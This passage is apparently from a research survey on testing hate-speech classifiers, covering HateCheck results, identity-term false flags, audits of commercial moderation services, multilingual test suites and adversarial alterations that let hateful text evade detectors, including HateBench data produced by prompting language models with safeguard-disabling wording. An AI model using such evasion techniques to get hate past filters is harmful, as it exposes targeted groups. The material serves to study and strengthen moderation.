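Five annotators from a trained team of ten checked each HateCheck case. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.93, far higher than is usual for real posts. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these cases and all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases, 2,563 of them (68.8%) hateful. Agreement was high partly because HateCheck leaves out disputed material, so it covers cases that people find easy.

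### Results from 2020 and 2021

Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers. Two were BERT models, one trained on Davidson's tweets and one on Founta's, with held-out macro F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3. The others were Perspective's identity-attack score, as of December 2020, and SiftNinja, a commercial service they tested in January 2021. The table shows the percentage of cases each classifier got right on some of the tests. Random guessing would give 50%.

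| Test | Right answer | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion ("I hate GROUP") | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Hate using a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Profanity without hate | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
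| Hate using a negated positive statement | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter speech that refers to hate | Harmless | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Neutral sentences naming a group | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive sentences naming a group | Harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
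| All 29 tests | | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |

The BERT models and Perspective could tell ordinary swearing from hate, but they handled negation badly. Perspective flagged 96.4% of the hateful sentences built on a negation, such as "GROUP lives do not matter", and 96.2% of the harmless ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. Both BERT models flagged the harmless sentences more often than the hateful ones. SiftNinja's high scores on harmless sentences mean little, because it flagged only 9% of the hateful cases in the whole suite.

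Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves without malice. The BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets correctly classified all 15 cases containing one such word and misclassified all 47 cases containing three other reclaimed slurs. It had apparently learned to label each word the same way regardless of how people used it. A platform that relied on these classifiers would often have removed posts by targets of hate speech and by people arguing against it.

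Five more tests contain hateful sentences with altered spelling.

| Spelling change | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 |
| Characters missing | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 |
| Spaces between words missing | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 |
| Spaces added within words | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |
| Letters replaced with look-alike digits or symbols | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 |

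Added spaces did the most damage to the BERT models, which missed more than half of the sentences containing them. All the misspelled sentences are hateful, so a classifier that flagged every oddly spelled text would pass all five tests. The changes are also fixed in advance, whereas an attacker can search for one that fools a particular classifier.

### What the totals mean

The first BERT model had an accuracy of 63.2% on HateCheck. Its held-out score of 70.8 is a macro F1, so the difference of under eight points does not measure how much its performance dropped. A program that called every case hateful would have an accuracy of 68.8% on HateCheck, higher than either BERT model's.

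The published accuracies on hateful and harmless cases are enough to calculate fairer measures. One is balanced accuracy, the average of the two, which does not depend on what share of the cases are hateful.

| | Hateful cases correct | Harmless cases correct | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 100% | 0% | 68.8% | 50% | 41 |
| BERT (Davidson) | 75.5% | 36.0% | 63.2% | 56% | 56 |
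| BERT (Founta) | 65.5% | 48.5% | 60.2% | 57% | 56 |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 48.2% | 76.6% | 69% | 70 |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 86.6% | 33.2% | 48% | 30 |

The BERT models' balanced accuracy on HateCheck was only slightly better than guessing. Their macro F1 was about 14 points lower than on the held-out sets, but this comparison is rough because macro F1 depends on the share of hateful cases, which was 5% to 6% in the held-out sets and 69% in HateCheck.

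Current models do far better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) prompted four language models to classify the cases and reported balanced accuracies of 95.3% to 96.6%.

A classifier's overall score on HateCheck doesn't estimate how well it would work on a platform, because the HateCheck team chose how many cases to write for each test. Only 292 cases, or 8%, contain profanity or abuse with no protected target. According to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), offensive posts of that kind were the main reason for low precision on real tweets.

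Passing a HateCheck test is also weaker evidence than failing one. A classifier that passes the test of negated hate has avoided one kind of mistake on 133 short sentences, but it may still fail on longer or less direct ones. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend using HateCheck in addition to held-out tests on real posts.

A model that does badly on negation may be unable to represent it, or its training data may have had too few examples, and the score does not show which. The scores on neutral sentences about groups are easier to interpret. The two BERT models have the same architecture but scored 20.6% and 58.7%, so the difference must come largely from the tweets they were trained on.

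### Why group names cause false flags

The BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets flagged 79% of HateCheck's neutral sentences about groups, but only 12% of its insults aimed at objects. A team at Jigsaw had already seen this problem in an early toxicity classifier, which gave a high score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the error to the 127,820 Wikipedia comments in the training data in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017).

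They counted how often words for various identities appeared. "Gay" was in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, drawn from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, Bayes' rule gives

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

In this dataset, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about one in ten comments overall, so a classifier could use the word to predict the toxic label. The imbalance was smaller for "Muslim", which was twice as common in toxic comments as overall, and for "black", which was only slightly more common.

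To test this explanation, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented words. Nearly all the passages were harmless, and the team added enough of them that examples containing each word were toxic about as often as examples in the whole dataset. Because toxic comments tend to be short, they balanced the examples separately at each length. As a control, they trained other models with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

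They then ran the models on 77,000 sentences made from templates, half toxic and half not, such as "I am a GROUP person, ask me anything". For each identity term *t*, they compared the false-positive rate on sentences with that term (FPR_t) with the rate on all sentences (FPR), and added up the gaps:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

The sum was 74.1 for the original models, 77.7 with random passages and 52.9 with the balanced ones. With 51 terms, the sum for a single model cannot exceed 51, so these figures presumably combine the ten models that the team trained for each condition. If so, balancing reduced the average gap from about 15 percentage points to about 10. The random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of added examples rather than their number.

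On ordinary held-out comments, the original and balanced models had almost identical AUCs (0.960 and 0.959), so that test missed the difference in bias.

Computing the AUC separately for each group can miss the bias too. If a classifier adds 0.3 to the score of every comment that mentions one group, toxic comments about that group still rank above harmless ones, so the AUC stays high. Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed pinned AUC, which they compute on comments about the group plus an equally large sample of all comments. The pinned AUC falls when inflated scores rank harmless comments about the group above toxic comments about others. In a simulated example with three groups, the ordinary AUC was 0.93 for each, but the pinned AUC was 0.79 for the group with inflated scores and 0.84 for the other two.

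### An audit of five commercial services

Seven years later, commercial classifiers still had this bias. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five moderation services between March and August 2024. They used posts from Civil Comments, HateXplain, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of posts that often imply a stereotype without stating it. Each cell shows the percentage of harmless posts the service flagged, then the percentage of hateful posts it missed.

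| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | – | 9.0 / 53.4 |
| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 |

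The blank cell is for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, where the published error rates do not match the published accuracy.

The services wrongly flagged many of the harmless posts in HateXplain, whose creators had found posts by searching for hateful terms. On ToxiGen, where slurs are rare, most of the services missed at least half of the hate. Perspective missed three quarters of it, but its AUC there was 0.83, so part of the problem was its threshold for flagging posts. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, which its developer, Jigsaw, had published, and 0.70 on HateXplain.

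The audit reports results for individual groups mostly as pinned AUCs. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service scored between 0.82 and 0.93 for all eight groups. Google's scored 0.49 for sentences about Jewish people and 0.41 for sentences about disabled people, no better than a random ranking. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 sentences about Jewish people although only 200 were toxic, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Its false-positive rate reached 99% for one group. Most services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's was especially likely to miss hate against Asian and Latino people.

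Such differences could come from the datasets, for example if the harmless sentences about one group happen to be harder to classify. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues swapped the group names and left the rest of each sentence alone. They paired 34 words for minority groups with words for a majority, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian", and calculated

difference = score with the majority word − score with the minority word

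A negative difference means the minority word raises the score. The sentence "Being GROUP is fun" averaged 0.42 across the five services with "Muslim" and 0.36 with "Christian", a difference of −0.06. It averaged 0.21 with "Asian" and 0.33 with "White", a difference of +0.12.

The team did this for 25,738 pairs of sentences from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain. Words for LGBTQ+ people raised the score in every service, and the average difference for "gay" was −0.24. Words for women and Black people had a small effect, and words for Latino people usually lowered the score. Amazon's service had the largest differences, for Muslims and Jews, but only in harmless sentences. In hateful sentences, the other words had already raised the score, so the group name could add little.

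Google's service raised many false flags but did not react strongly to words for Muslims, which is hard to explain. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that nearby words such as "Islam" caused the false flags, but "Islam" was one of the words they swapped.

The method assumes that swapping one group name for another does not change whether a sentence is hateful, which is reasonable for short templates but doubtful for real posts. A conspiracy theory about Jews running the government is no longer the same stereotype when it is about Christians, so a classifier may be right to give the second version a lower score. About 85% of the pairs from HateXplain came from hateful posts, so the template results are more reliable than the HateXplain results, though the templates include no words for disabled people.

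Finally, two of the researchers read 928 posts that the services had wrongly flagged and 1,086 that they had missed. They used SHAP, a method that hides words in different combinations to estimate how much each one contributes to the score. Of the 50 words that contributed most to false flags by Google's service, 26 were names of groups. Neutral mentions of a group made up 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of the false flags, and counter speech made up 6% to 9%. These shares don't show how often a service flags counter speech, because counter speech can make up a small share of the false flags even if the service flags all of it, when the dataset contains little. The researchers also judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false flags to be hateful, so some of the services' apparent errors were errors in the labels.

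The chat filter on the streaming site Twitch had a similar weakness. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive expressions that were not slurs. The filter blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear.

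### Missed hate against particular groups

Group names can also make a classifier miss hate. On the HateCheck templates, the BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets classified 34.9% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other six groups. The model trained on Founta's tweets did worst on sentences about disabled people (37.1%) and women (52.3%). Perspective's accuracy was close to 80% for every group.

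This gap has shrunk but not disappeared. Wang and Song tested four models on the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven groups, comparing each model's error rate on one group with its error rate on the other six. Two of the models missed hateful sentences more often when they were about women, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. The models' explanations often described such a sentence as personal dislike or as a remark about one individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not significantly reduce the gap.

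Some apparent bias came from the test itself. The model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of HateCheck's harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of these errors were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When sentences were identical except for the group named, the error rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for Black people than for other groups.

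### HateCheck in other languages

*MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 cases in total. Native speakers adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally and chose seven groups to suit each language. They dropped the tests of reclaimed slurs and of harmless words that look like slurs, which have no equivalent in most of these languages. They also wrote new spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin.

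The team tested XLM-T, a multilingual model pretrained partly on tweets, after fine-tuning it on tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Its macro F1 score fell from 84.7 on held-out data to 69.5 on the suite in Spanish, and from 76.3 to 69.6 in Italian. Its best result on the suite was in Mandarin (71.5), although it had no hate-speech training in that language, and its worst were in Arabic (59.4) and Hindi (58.1).

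Accuracy was again low on negated hate, ranging from 10.0% in Hindi to 43.6% in Mandarin, and on counter speech that quotes hate, ranging from 10.3% in Arabic to 61.4% in Polish. Altered spelling was less of a problem than it had been for the English BERT models. Accuracy was between 58.0% and 89.7% even with added spaces, the hardest spelling change for those models.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) provides similar tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts used national laws to help choose the protected groups, adding, for example, people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam. Three native speakers checked each case, and the team kept only the 13,579 on which all three agreed. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models, without fine-tuning.

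| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemini (Google) | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 |
| Gemma (Google, open-weight) | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 |
| Pangea (open-weight) | 68.3 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 73.9 |

About two thirds of the cases are hateful, so a classifier that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 80 on the hateful class but a macro F1 of about 40. The differences between models and languages are therefore easier to interpret than the scores. Pangea did worst on Tagalog, which its pretraining had not covered.

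Most models handled threats and slurs well but did poorly on negated hate and worst on counter speech. Fine-tuning the open-weight models on existing datasets in each language raised Gemma's score from 83.1 to 88.7 in Vietnamese but lowered it from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin, which Ng and colleagues tested with an earlier suite for Singapore. Fine-tuning improved results on counter speech in several languages, but many of the models still did worse there than random guessing.

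## What happens when hateful text is altered to avoid detection

HateCheck tests every classifier on the same misspelled sentences, but a person can keep rewording a post until it gets past a particular filter. Researchers imitate this with programs that alter a hateful text until a particular classifier stops flagging it. In the best-known tests, classifiers that score well on held-out data miss most of this adversarial text. But some of it is no longer hateful, and much of it doesn't resemble anything people post.

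Papers from 2017 and 2018 got altered insults past Perspective, but when Ye, Le and Lee rescored two of the 2017 examples in 2022 for *NoisyHate* (2023), the toxicity scores had risen from 0.20 to 0.88 and from 0.13 to 0.86.

### Characters, words and sentences

A perturbation is a change to a text that is intended to keep its meaning. Researchers usually classify perturbations by the size of the unit that changes.

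| Level | What changes | Harmless example, starting from "The soup is terrible" | Main effect on a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Spelling, spacing, capitals or symbols | "The soup is terrrible" | Breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces |
| Word | One word for another | "The soup is ghastly" | Removes a cue word |
| Sentence | The whole wording | "I would not serve this soup to a dog" | Produces phrasing that is rare in the training data |

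Character changes work because models like BERT process text in pieces, not letter by letter. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into words and word fragments from a fixed list of about 30,000. A common word is usually a single piece, whose meaning the network has learned from thousands of contexts. A misspelled version is probably not on the list, so the tokenizer breaks it into several fragments that rarely occur together in the training text. A human reader hardly notices the error, but the network has little to connect the fragments with the original word.

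The effect of a character change also depends on how a classifier prepares its text. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested a method that swaps ordinary letters for accented ones. It caused RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, to misclassify at least 99% of texts. BERT misclassified only 1% to 13%, because the version they used strips accents first.

Changing words can help hateful text avoid detection because classifiers depend on certain words. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) replaced each word in 1,000 texts with a placeholder and measured how three detectors' scores changed. "Gay" was the most influential word for all three, and most of the other highly influential words were names of groups or belittling words such as "inferior" and "weak". If a classifier relies on such a word, replacing it with a less common synonym can lower the score below the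 detection threshold without changing the sentence's meaning.

Rewriting a whole sentence can remove both the cue words and the familiar word order. It is also the change most likely to alter the meaning, because the new sentence need not keep any of the original wording.

The three levels suit English better than languages such as Chinese, in which one character is often a whole word. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) instead sorts Korean alterations into five classes: changes of sound, changes of appearance, mixed scripts or languages, changed letter order, and added symbols. It also cites a Chinese benchmark on which same-sounding characters and emoji caused large drops in detection.

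People can alter a post only so much before their readers stop understanding it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, studied this limit using false statements about COVID-19. They altered 20 statements in seven ways and at five strengths, then asked language models to detect the misinformation and, separately, to recover the original words. Heavier alteration generally made both tasks harder. With GPT-4o-mini, half of the statements escaped detection after an average of 2.7 code words, but the model could recover the original only 40% of the time after a single code word. Unfamiliar misspellings stayed readable, and the model still detected over 80% of those statements at the heaviest level. People who share a slang would understand more code words than the model did, so the limit for a real community is probably higher.

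### Random noise and chosen changes

Typing errors change characters too, but nobody chooses them to mislead a classifier. Let s(x) be the classifier's score for a post x, t its threshold, and N(x) the set of altered versions that a test allows. A noise test picks one version x′ at random and counts the post as caught if s(x′) ≥ t. Under an attack, the post counts as caught only if every version is:

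min s(x′) ≥ t, over all x′ in N(x)

Suppose a classifier misses 2% of the misspelled versions of a hateful post. A test with random misspellings would measure its recall on such posts as 98%. But an attacker can try many versions, and if each escaped detection independently, the chance that at least one of 100 escapes would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Versions of the same post are not independent, and no program can try them all, but the calculation shows how a classifier that handles typing errors well can still fail badly against a deliberate attack.

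*Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (Abusager and Saquer, 2026) compares a standard RoBERTa with the paper's own extension, RoBERTa-OTA, in a noise test on 3,000 tweets. RoBERTa-OTA adds a small network that represents categories of hate. The table gives F1 scores at the heaviest level of each kind of noise.

| Random change | RoBERTa | RoBERTa-OTA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 98.5 |
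| Characters inserted (15%) | 81.2 | 85.8 |
| Characters substituted (15%) | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Characters deleted (15%) | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| Words deleted (30%) | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| Abbreviations (30%) | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| Slang (30%) | 97.5 | 98.5 |

The largest gap between the models is 4.6 points, for inserted characters, but they already differed by 1 point without any noise. Abusager and Saquer attribute the rest to the extension's knowledge of hate categories. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the model, in which the added network has the same output for every tweet and so cannot help with a particular misspelled one. An extra attention layer in the extended model is a more likely cause.

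The test has other weaknesses. The models sorted hateful tweets by target (age, ethnicity, gender, religion or other). The data had no harmless tweets, so the results do not show whether noise makes a classifier miss hate or flag harmless tweets. Both models also scored higher on the unaltered sample than in cross-validation, where they reached 95.0 and 96.1, so the sample may include tweets they had trained on. The slang scores are identical at 10%, 20% and 30%, which suggests that the procedure changed few words.

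### Success rate and recall under attack

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate. Le and colleagues define this as the share of texts that the classifier gets wrong after alteration, out of those it classified correctly before. Recall under attack is the share of all hateful posts that the classifier still flags.

- Attack success rate = posts that escape after alteration / posts caught before alteration
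- Recall under attack = posts caught after alteration / all hateful posts

Suppose a classifier catches 800 of 1,000 hateful posts, and 480 of those after someone alters them. The other 320 escape, so the success rate is 320/800, or 40%. Recall falls from 80% to 480/1,000, or 48%. If the 200 posts that the classifier missed at the start stay missed, the two measures are linked:

recall under attack = original recall × (1 − success rate) = 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

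An attack can have a low success rate even against a very poor classifier. If another classifier catches only 200 of the 1,000 posts and misses 20 of those once they are altered, the attack's success rate is 10%, but the classifier's recall under attack is only 18%. A program that flags everything would get a perfect result, as it would on HateCheck's spelling tests, so a useful test also needs harmless posts.

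Both measures assume that the altered posts are still hateful. If human readers find that 80 of the 320 escapes are no longer hateful, only 240 are valid, and the valid success rate is 240/800, or 30%. Recall also changes, because the set now has 920 hateful posts. The classifier catches 480 of them, or 52%, if all 480 are still hateful. People have to judge whether altered posts are still hateful, and most teams check only a few dozen texts.

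### HateBench

Shen and colleagues applied such attacks to hate speech written by language models. They had six models write about 34 groups, using three prompts that asked for something negative and three that asked for something neutral or positive, each with and without wording that disables a model's safeguards. Three of the researchers labelled the results, with an agreement of 0.846 (Krippendorff's alpha), and removed the refusals. Of the remaining 7,838 texts, 3,641 were hateful, and about nine in ten of those came from models with disabled safeguards.

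The team first tested eight detectors on the unaltered texts. TweetHate, from Antypas and Camacho-Collados's work on merged Twitter datasets, did best, with a macro F1 of 0.864. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.852, Perspective 0.821, and the weakest detector 0.730. Scores varied widely with the source of the text.

| Source of text | Perspective | OpenAI Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
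| GPT-3.5 | 0.878 | 0.905 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4 | 0.621 | 0.658 | 0.824 |
| Vicuna | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.949 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.855 | 0.899 | 0.917 |
| Dolly2 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.787 |
| OPT | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.731 |
| People (Measuring Hate Speech corpus) | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.742 |

The detectors mostly did better on machine-written text than on posts by people, perhaps because text written on request about a named group is more explicit than ordinary posts.

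Shen and colleagues' figures suggest that Perspective scored low on GPT-4's texts mainly because it flagged harmless ones as hateful. GPT-4 wrote 321 hateful and 726 harmless texts, and Perspective classified only 46.3% of the harmless ones correctly. With that many false flags, its macro F1 could not have exceeded about 0.63 even if it had caught every hateful text. It scored 0.621, so it must have missed very few. More than half of the harmless texts contained profanity, often to intensify praise, and Perspective evidently mistook the profanity for hate. Its results therefore don't support the conclusion Shen and colleagues drew from the low scores on GPT-4's texts, that detectors probably cannot identify hate speech from more capable models.

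For the attacks, the team selected 120 hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate had all flagged. They altered these texts with five automatic methods, and also ran one of the methods without letting it change the names of groups. For each method and detector, they checked up to 30 altered texts to see whether they were still hateful towards the same group. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, then the share of checked texts that were still equally hateful, both in percent.

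| What changed | Perspective | OpenAI Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 78.2 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 87.5 | 75.8 / 81.0 |
| Characters and words | 84.9 / 84.6 | 83.3 / 88.5 | 78.3 / 100 |
| Words (method A) | 93.3 / 71.4 | 90.3 / 83.3 | 88.3 / 76.9 |
| Words (method B) | 96.6 / 73.3 | 97.4 / 92.6 | 97.5 / 85.7 |
| Words (method B), group names kept | 85.2 / 95.4 | 95.5 / 96.2 | 95.2 / 100 |
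| Whole sentences | 82.4 / 34.8 | 93.9 / 44.4 | 83.3 / 39.1 |

Multiplying the two figures gives a rough valid success rate. The rate is only 29% to 42% for rewritten sentences, because most of them had lost their hatefulness or their target. It is 71% to 90% for method B. Protecting the group names lowered method B's raw success rate but raised its valid rate to between 81% and 95%. Altered group names were the main reason texts stopped being hateful, so in many of the raw successes the detector was right to label the text as not hateful.

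Comparing the results with the noise test shows how much it matters which changes are made. Randomly deleting 15% of characters leaves a five-letter word intact only 44% of the time (0.85⁵), yet RoBERTa still classified 77% of the tweets correctly. The character-level attack on the three detectors changed only about one word in eight, and roughly three quarters of the texts escaped detection. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

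The attacks also assume unusual access to a detector. The methods that changed characters or words used the detector's scores, which ordinary users can't see, and queried it between 82 and 504 times per text on average. A platform could notice hundreds of near-identical posts. Shen and colleagues also used imitations of the detectors to prepare texts, then submitted each text to the real detector once. Between 21% and 50% escaped detection.

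### The 2026 replication

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, a replication from September 2026, confirms the main findings. TweetHate was again the best detector on the original dataset, with an F1 of 0.844. On the original 120 texts, eight of the twelve attack success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were within one percentage point of the published ones, and word changes were again the most effective attack.

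The replication team also generated new texts with nine language models. The current version of GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models produced no hateful texts, even with the prompts meant to disable their safeguards. A small model from Mistral produced 1,253 hateful texts.

#### Thresholds

Shen and colleagues had not published their thresholds, so the replication team had to reconstruct them. To compare detectors itself, the team used the threshold that gave each one its highest F1. TweetHate's F1 barely changed with the threshold, Perspective's fell on either side of a peak, and a BERT model trained on HateXplain had an F1 that dropped sharply outside a narrow range. Because the team picked the thresholds on the test texts, all of these scores are somewhat optimistic. These thresholds also led nearly every detector to flag many harmless texts about gay people, a side effect that did not appear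 with the original results.

A more serious problem affected the attacks on OpenAI's service. The original team used a threshold of 0.055 to decide whether the service had caught a text, but a higher one to decide whether the altered version had escaped. A text that scored between the two thresholds therefore counted as caught and then as an escape, even if nothing in it had changed. Six of the 120 texts had such scores.

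The replication team suspects that the mismatch inflated the success rates. The six texts may have contributed little to this, because the original calculation seems to have left them out, as the definition of success rate requires. Most of the published rates for OpenAI's service match whole numbers out of 114, not 120. For example, 83 out of 114 is 72.8%. But other texts just above the higher threshold would have needed only a small change to escape detection, and these could still have raised the rates.

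On a fresh random sample of 120 texts from the same dataset, success rates averaged 0.062 lower. The paper reports this figure for OpenAI's service and TweetHate, but it matches the results in its tables for Perspective and TweetHate. In the same tables, the average drop for OpenAI's newer model is only about 0.02. The mismatched threshold belonged to OpenAI's service, so it doesn't obviously explain a drop for Perspective and TweetHate.

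Chance is another possible explanation. A success rate of 80% measured on 120 texts has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. All twelve comparisons also used the same two samples, but the replication's significance test treats the comparisons as independent.

#### Lost hatefulness and the newer OpenAI model

The replication team read ten altered texts for each combination of method and detector. Among the sentences rewritten to evade detection, 3 of 10 were still as hateful as before for Perspective, 7 of 10 for OpenAI's newer model and 8 of 10 for TweetHate. The original study reported shares between 35% and 44%. Samples of ten are too small to show which study's figures are more accurate, but both studies found that rewriting can remove the hate along with the cue words.

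This matters for judging OpenAI's newer moderation model, which the replication team tested on the original texts in place of the retired one. The success rate fell for most methods, including by 1.7 points for character changes, but rose by 1.7 points for method B when group names didn't have to be kept. Some of those method B texts no longer attacked a protected group, so the newer model may have been right not to flag them. Method B with group names kept is the fairer test. Its success rate fell from 95.5% to 82.5%, so the newer model does better than the retired one but still misses most of the altered hate.

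#### An automatic judge

The replication team had too many new texts to label by hand, so it used another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, to label them. On the original dataset, GPT-5-mini's labels matched the human labels 86.4% of the time.

A judge's errors can change which detector looks best. On the original texts, with human labels, TweetHate scored slightly higher than OpenAI's newer moderation model (0.844 against 0.838). On the new texts, with the judge's labels, the OpenAI model scored higher (0.891 against 0.824). The replication team suspects that the judge and the moderation model agree partly because the same company made both. The two comparisons also used different texts, so it is unclear how much the shared maker affected the scores.

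### Alterations by real users

Attack programs produce many spellings that people do not use. Le and colleagues had three of these programs misspell offensive words, then searched for the misspellings in real comments. For the program with the most natural-looking misspellings, at least 50 Reddit users had written 51.6% of its misspellings of five common insults. But only 7.1% of its misspellings of a much longer list of words appeared in 34 million news comments. For the other two programs, the shares were at most 3.2% on Reddit and below 0.3% in the news comments.

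People repeat letters, insert hyphens, spell words by sound and capitalise part of a word to add a second meaning, as in "repubLIEcans". *CRYPTEXT* (2023) notes that such changes often follow no fixed rule and can depend on context, which makes them hard for a program to generate. People also make many of these changes for emphasis or mockery, and would do so even if there were no filters.

Ye and colleagues took toxic comments from Civil Comments and altered one important word in each, using spellings collected from social media. Crowd workers rejected the unconvincing alterations, which left 1,339 comments. With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the altered ones. If it still missed every comment it had missed before the change, the alterations hid about 17% of the comments it had originally caught.

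BERT caught 55.7% of the altered comments. The models tested, including BERT, scored between 81.4% and 91.5% on the originals, so the alterations' success rate against BERT was between roughly 32% and 39%. BERT may have been at a disadvantage because the team used a BERT model to find the important words.

Le and colleagues also used spellings by real people, but had a program choose the ones that lowered the classifier's score most. The program's success rate against BERT on toxic comments was 72%. The two studies used different comments and trained models, but the gap between their results suggests that much of the drop in performance comes from choosing spellings to target the classifier, even when people use all of those spellings.

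Neither study measures how common altered spellings are in toxic posts. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* for communities around otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. They used a language model to find toxic posts on Reddit and Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and to identify the expressions that made them toxic. They found 4,013 different expressions in Chinese and 606 in English.

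| Share of toxic expressions | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.5% | 16.2% |
| Abbreviations | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Replaced characters | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Emoji in place of words | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Any of these | 39.9% | 22.8% |

Only two of the 606 English expressions used replaced characters, the kind of change closest to a character-level attack. Slang was far more common, and a benchmark made of misspellings would not test it. The table counts each expression once, however often people used it, so it does not give the share of toxic posts with altered wording. The shares are also lower bounds, because they leave out posts that the language model missed, which may be the most heavily altered. Also, toxic posts about games are not necessarily hate speech.

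Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether an author used slang to avoid moderation or to sound like other fans. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), a study of tweets that people revised before posting, comes closer to observing a response to moderation. It compares drafts with the posted versions, using categories that include disguising a swear word and abbreviating one, and it counts both kinds of revision as equally offensive.

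## Training data and methods meant to make classifiers robust

Developers can respond to altered text by collecting new training data, cleaning up each post before classifying it, changing the training procedure or combining several classifiers. Each method has raised scores on altered text in at least some tests, but how much they lower scores on ordinary posts varies. Studies rarely test whether the gains hold against changes absent from the training data.

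### Posts written to fool the current model

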